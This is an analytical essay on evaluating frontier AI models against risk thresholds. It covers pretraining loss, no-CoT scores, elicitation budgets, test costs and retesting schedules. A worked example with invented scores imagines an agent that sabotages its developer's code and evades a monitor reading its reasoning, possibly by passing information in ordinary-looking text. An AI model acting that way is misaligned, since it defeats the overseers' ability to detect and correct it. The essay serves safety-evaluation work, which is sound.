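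A recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic about pretraining is a more direct warning. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It closely resembles a no-CoT test score because each prediction comes from a forward pass with no reasoning trace, though the two measures aren't the same.

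In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and argued that perplexity, another way of expressing this loss, should inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also wants "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind that reply. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

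| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

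A no-CoT test on the finished models would probably have caught some of that gain, because reinforcement learning can improve immediate answers too. But o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and the test would have removed the written reasoning that made them different. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. An alarm based only on no-CoT tests is likely to miss much of that kind of progress.

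The pretraining loss trend hasn't been stable either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that it has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Some of this acceleration could be an artefact, since OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change. GPT-5.5, the newest model in Ward and colleagues' study, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. If better pretraining also improves immediate answers, the GPT-6 models may have no-CoT horizons well above the yearly doubling trend.

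Loss per token is also harder to compare across models than no-CoT scores on shared questions, because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a word equally well, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two, the second has half the average loss per token.

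A sudden rise in a no-CoT score is still a good reason to run the full misuse tests early, but a flat score doesn't justify skipping them.

Using the score as a limit might also change what developers build. Kaplan worries that a cap on loss would push them towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A cap on no-CoT scores would give developers a similar incentive to move a model's reasoning into its trace. That would not prevent misuse, but it would help people monitor the model. Pachocki's proposal, which ties its limits to progress in monitoring, therefore makes more sense as a way to keep models monitorable than as a guard against attackers.

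### One model, three threat models

Suppose a developer has three worries about a new model. A lone user might ask it for advice on making a weapon. A well-funded team might use it to break into computer networks. The model might also sabotage its work on the developer's own code, where the plan is to use it as an agent with a monitor reading its reasoning trace.

The developer builds a set of 100 tasks for each worry and sets a threshold of 50% on each. The sabotage tasks are single decisions, such as noticing that nobody will review a change and choosing a harmful edit that looks harmless. These scores are invented:

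| Test condition | Weapons advice | Network intrusion | Sabotage decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 12% | 3% | 55% |
| Written reasoning, no tools | 38% | 15% | 78% |
| Public scaffold, $50 per task | 44% | 34% | 85% |
| Public scaffold, $5,000 per task | 48% | 58% | 88% |
| Expert scaffold, $5,000 per task | 63% | 70% | 91% |

The lone user can download a public scaffold and spend about $50. A developer that matches those conditions uses the 44% figure and finds the model below the threshold, while one that insists on the strongest elicitation uses the 63% figure and finds it above. On the curve, spending a hundred times more adds only 4 points, and the expert scaffold adds another 15. The verdict therefore depends on whether lone users will obtain something like the expert scaffold, which the developer can investigate.

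Even the 44% may be a poor guide to what the user could do with the advice. The developer would also want a trial with people, like the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of novices with and without a model. When reading the results, it would have to distinguish odds from success rates. CSIS, for example, reports a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success at protocol writing. If 10% of the people with only the internet had succeeded, the large effect of the model would have raised that to about 34%, not 47%.

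All these scores come from a version of the model without safeguards, since the developer is trying to judge whether it needs them.

There is little disagreement about the intrusion team. It can afford $5,000 per task and hire people to build a scaffold, so its realistic condition is close to the strongest one, and the model scores 70%. Even with the public scaffold, the model passes the threshold, reaching 50% at about $1,100 per task if success rises evenly with each tenfold increase in spending. A developer that tested only at $50 per task would have reported 34% and missed this, and the no-CoT score of 3% would have given no warning.

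The 70% may still be too high if the team would get only one attempt at a live target.

The monitored agent needs two scores, one with written reasoning and one without. With its normal tools and written reasoning, it makes the harmful decision successfully at least 85% of the time when instructed to, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable of sabotage. If that score were 5%, the monitor would matter much less. The developer could still argue that the agent would have to write down its plan, but the no-CoT score of 55% undermines this. The score of 91% under the strongest elicitation justifies asking for safeguards, but it doesn't show that reading the trace is a weak safeguard.

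The 55% applies to a single decision. If a serious act of sabotage needed three such decisions, and the agent's chances on each were independent, it would get through all three without written reasoning about 17% of the time. The rate could be higher, because the agent might pass information between steps in ordinary-looking text. These scores also don't measure how often the agent would attempt sabotage without instructions, which is a matter of typical performance and would require other evidence from the developer.

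If the developer used the no-CoT score for every threat model, it would flag only the agent and clear the intrusion team. With the strongest score, it would flag all three but learn nothing about whether the monitor works. Matching the condition to each threat model avoids both mistakes, but requires a difficult argument about what lone users will soon be able to do.

### Paying for large tests

In this example, five runs of each of the 100 intrusion tasks cost up to $25,000 with a budget of $50 per run, and up to $2.5 million with a budget of $5,000. Each total covers only one model, one scaffold and one kind of harm. A large developer can afford the higher total, but many outside testers can't. In real tests, the AI Security Institute's runs on the Cyber CTFs already allowed up to 17.75 billion tokens per model.

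McFadyen and colleagues accept that testing over such a wide range is expensive, but say it is necessary to tell a model that has nearly reached its limit from one that is still improving. Most of the expense comes from testing models that look safe. If a task counts as solved once the model first solves it, the success rate cannot fall as the budget grows, so testers can stop once the rate passes the threshold at a budget the attacker can afford. On the intrusion tasks, they could have stopped at about $1,100 per task and spent at most $550,000. To conclude that a model is below the threshold, they have to test up to the attacker's full budget.

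The developer can reasonably be asked to pay for the evidence, because it usually wants the model to be below the threshold. If it can't afford to test at the attacker's budget, it can extrapolate from its scores at smaller budgets and add a margin, or apply the safeguards. It shouldn't assume that the model would score the same at the attacker's budget as it did at a budget the developer could afford.

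### When to test again

The lone user's 44% is true only for the scaffolds that exist on the day of the test. Suppose public scaffolds improve enough to add one point a month. If the score is $m$ points below the threshold and rises by $r$ points a month, and the developer needs $d$ months to run a new test and put safeguards in place, it should start the next test no later than

$$t = \frac{m}{r} - d$$

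months after the last one. With a margin of 6 points and a delay of two months, that is four months. A model with a score of 49% would leave no time at all, so the developer would have to apply the safeguards before release.

The developer can't recall open weights, so the margin at release has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model. If that period is two years, the score can rise by 24 points, so the model would have to score 26% or lower at release. On these numbers, the developer could offer the model through its own service, with regular tests, but couldn't safely release the weights.

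Improvement is rarely this steady. A new scaffold can raise a score sharply, as one did for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. A developer can't know in advance when this will happen, so it should also test again when something relevant changes. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier models require recurring evaluations, incident reports, audit logs and a reassessment after any material change in a model's performance.

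Whether the developer needs new tests depends on what changed. If the price of running the model halves, a lone user with $50 can buy twice as many tokens, and the developer can read the new score off the existing curve of score against tokens. A better scaffold requires new runs because the existing curve was measured with the old one. Further training can change what the model does in a single forward pass, so the developer should repeat the test without chain of thought before continuing to rely on the monitor. If someone steals the weights, the developer should judge the model as if it had released them publicly.

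The developer can save resources on routine checks by trying a new scaffold only on tasks that the model failed before. In the weapons-advice set, the model failed 56 of the 100 tasks, and six new successes would bring it to the threshold if it still passed the other 44. Some of those successes would come from luck, since a model retrying failed tasks will occasionally succeed even with the old scaffold. If the model gains about six successes, the developer should therefore run the full test with the new scaffold and have the safeguards ready while it runs.
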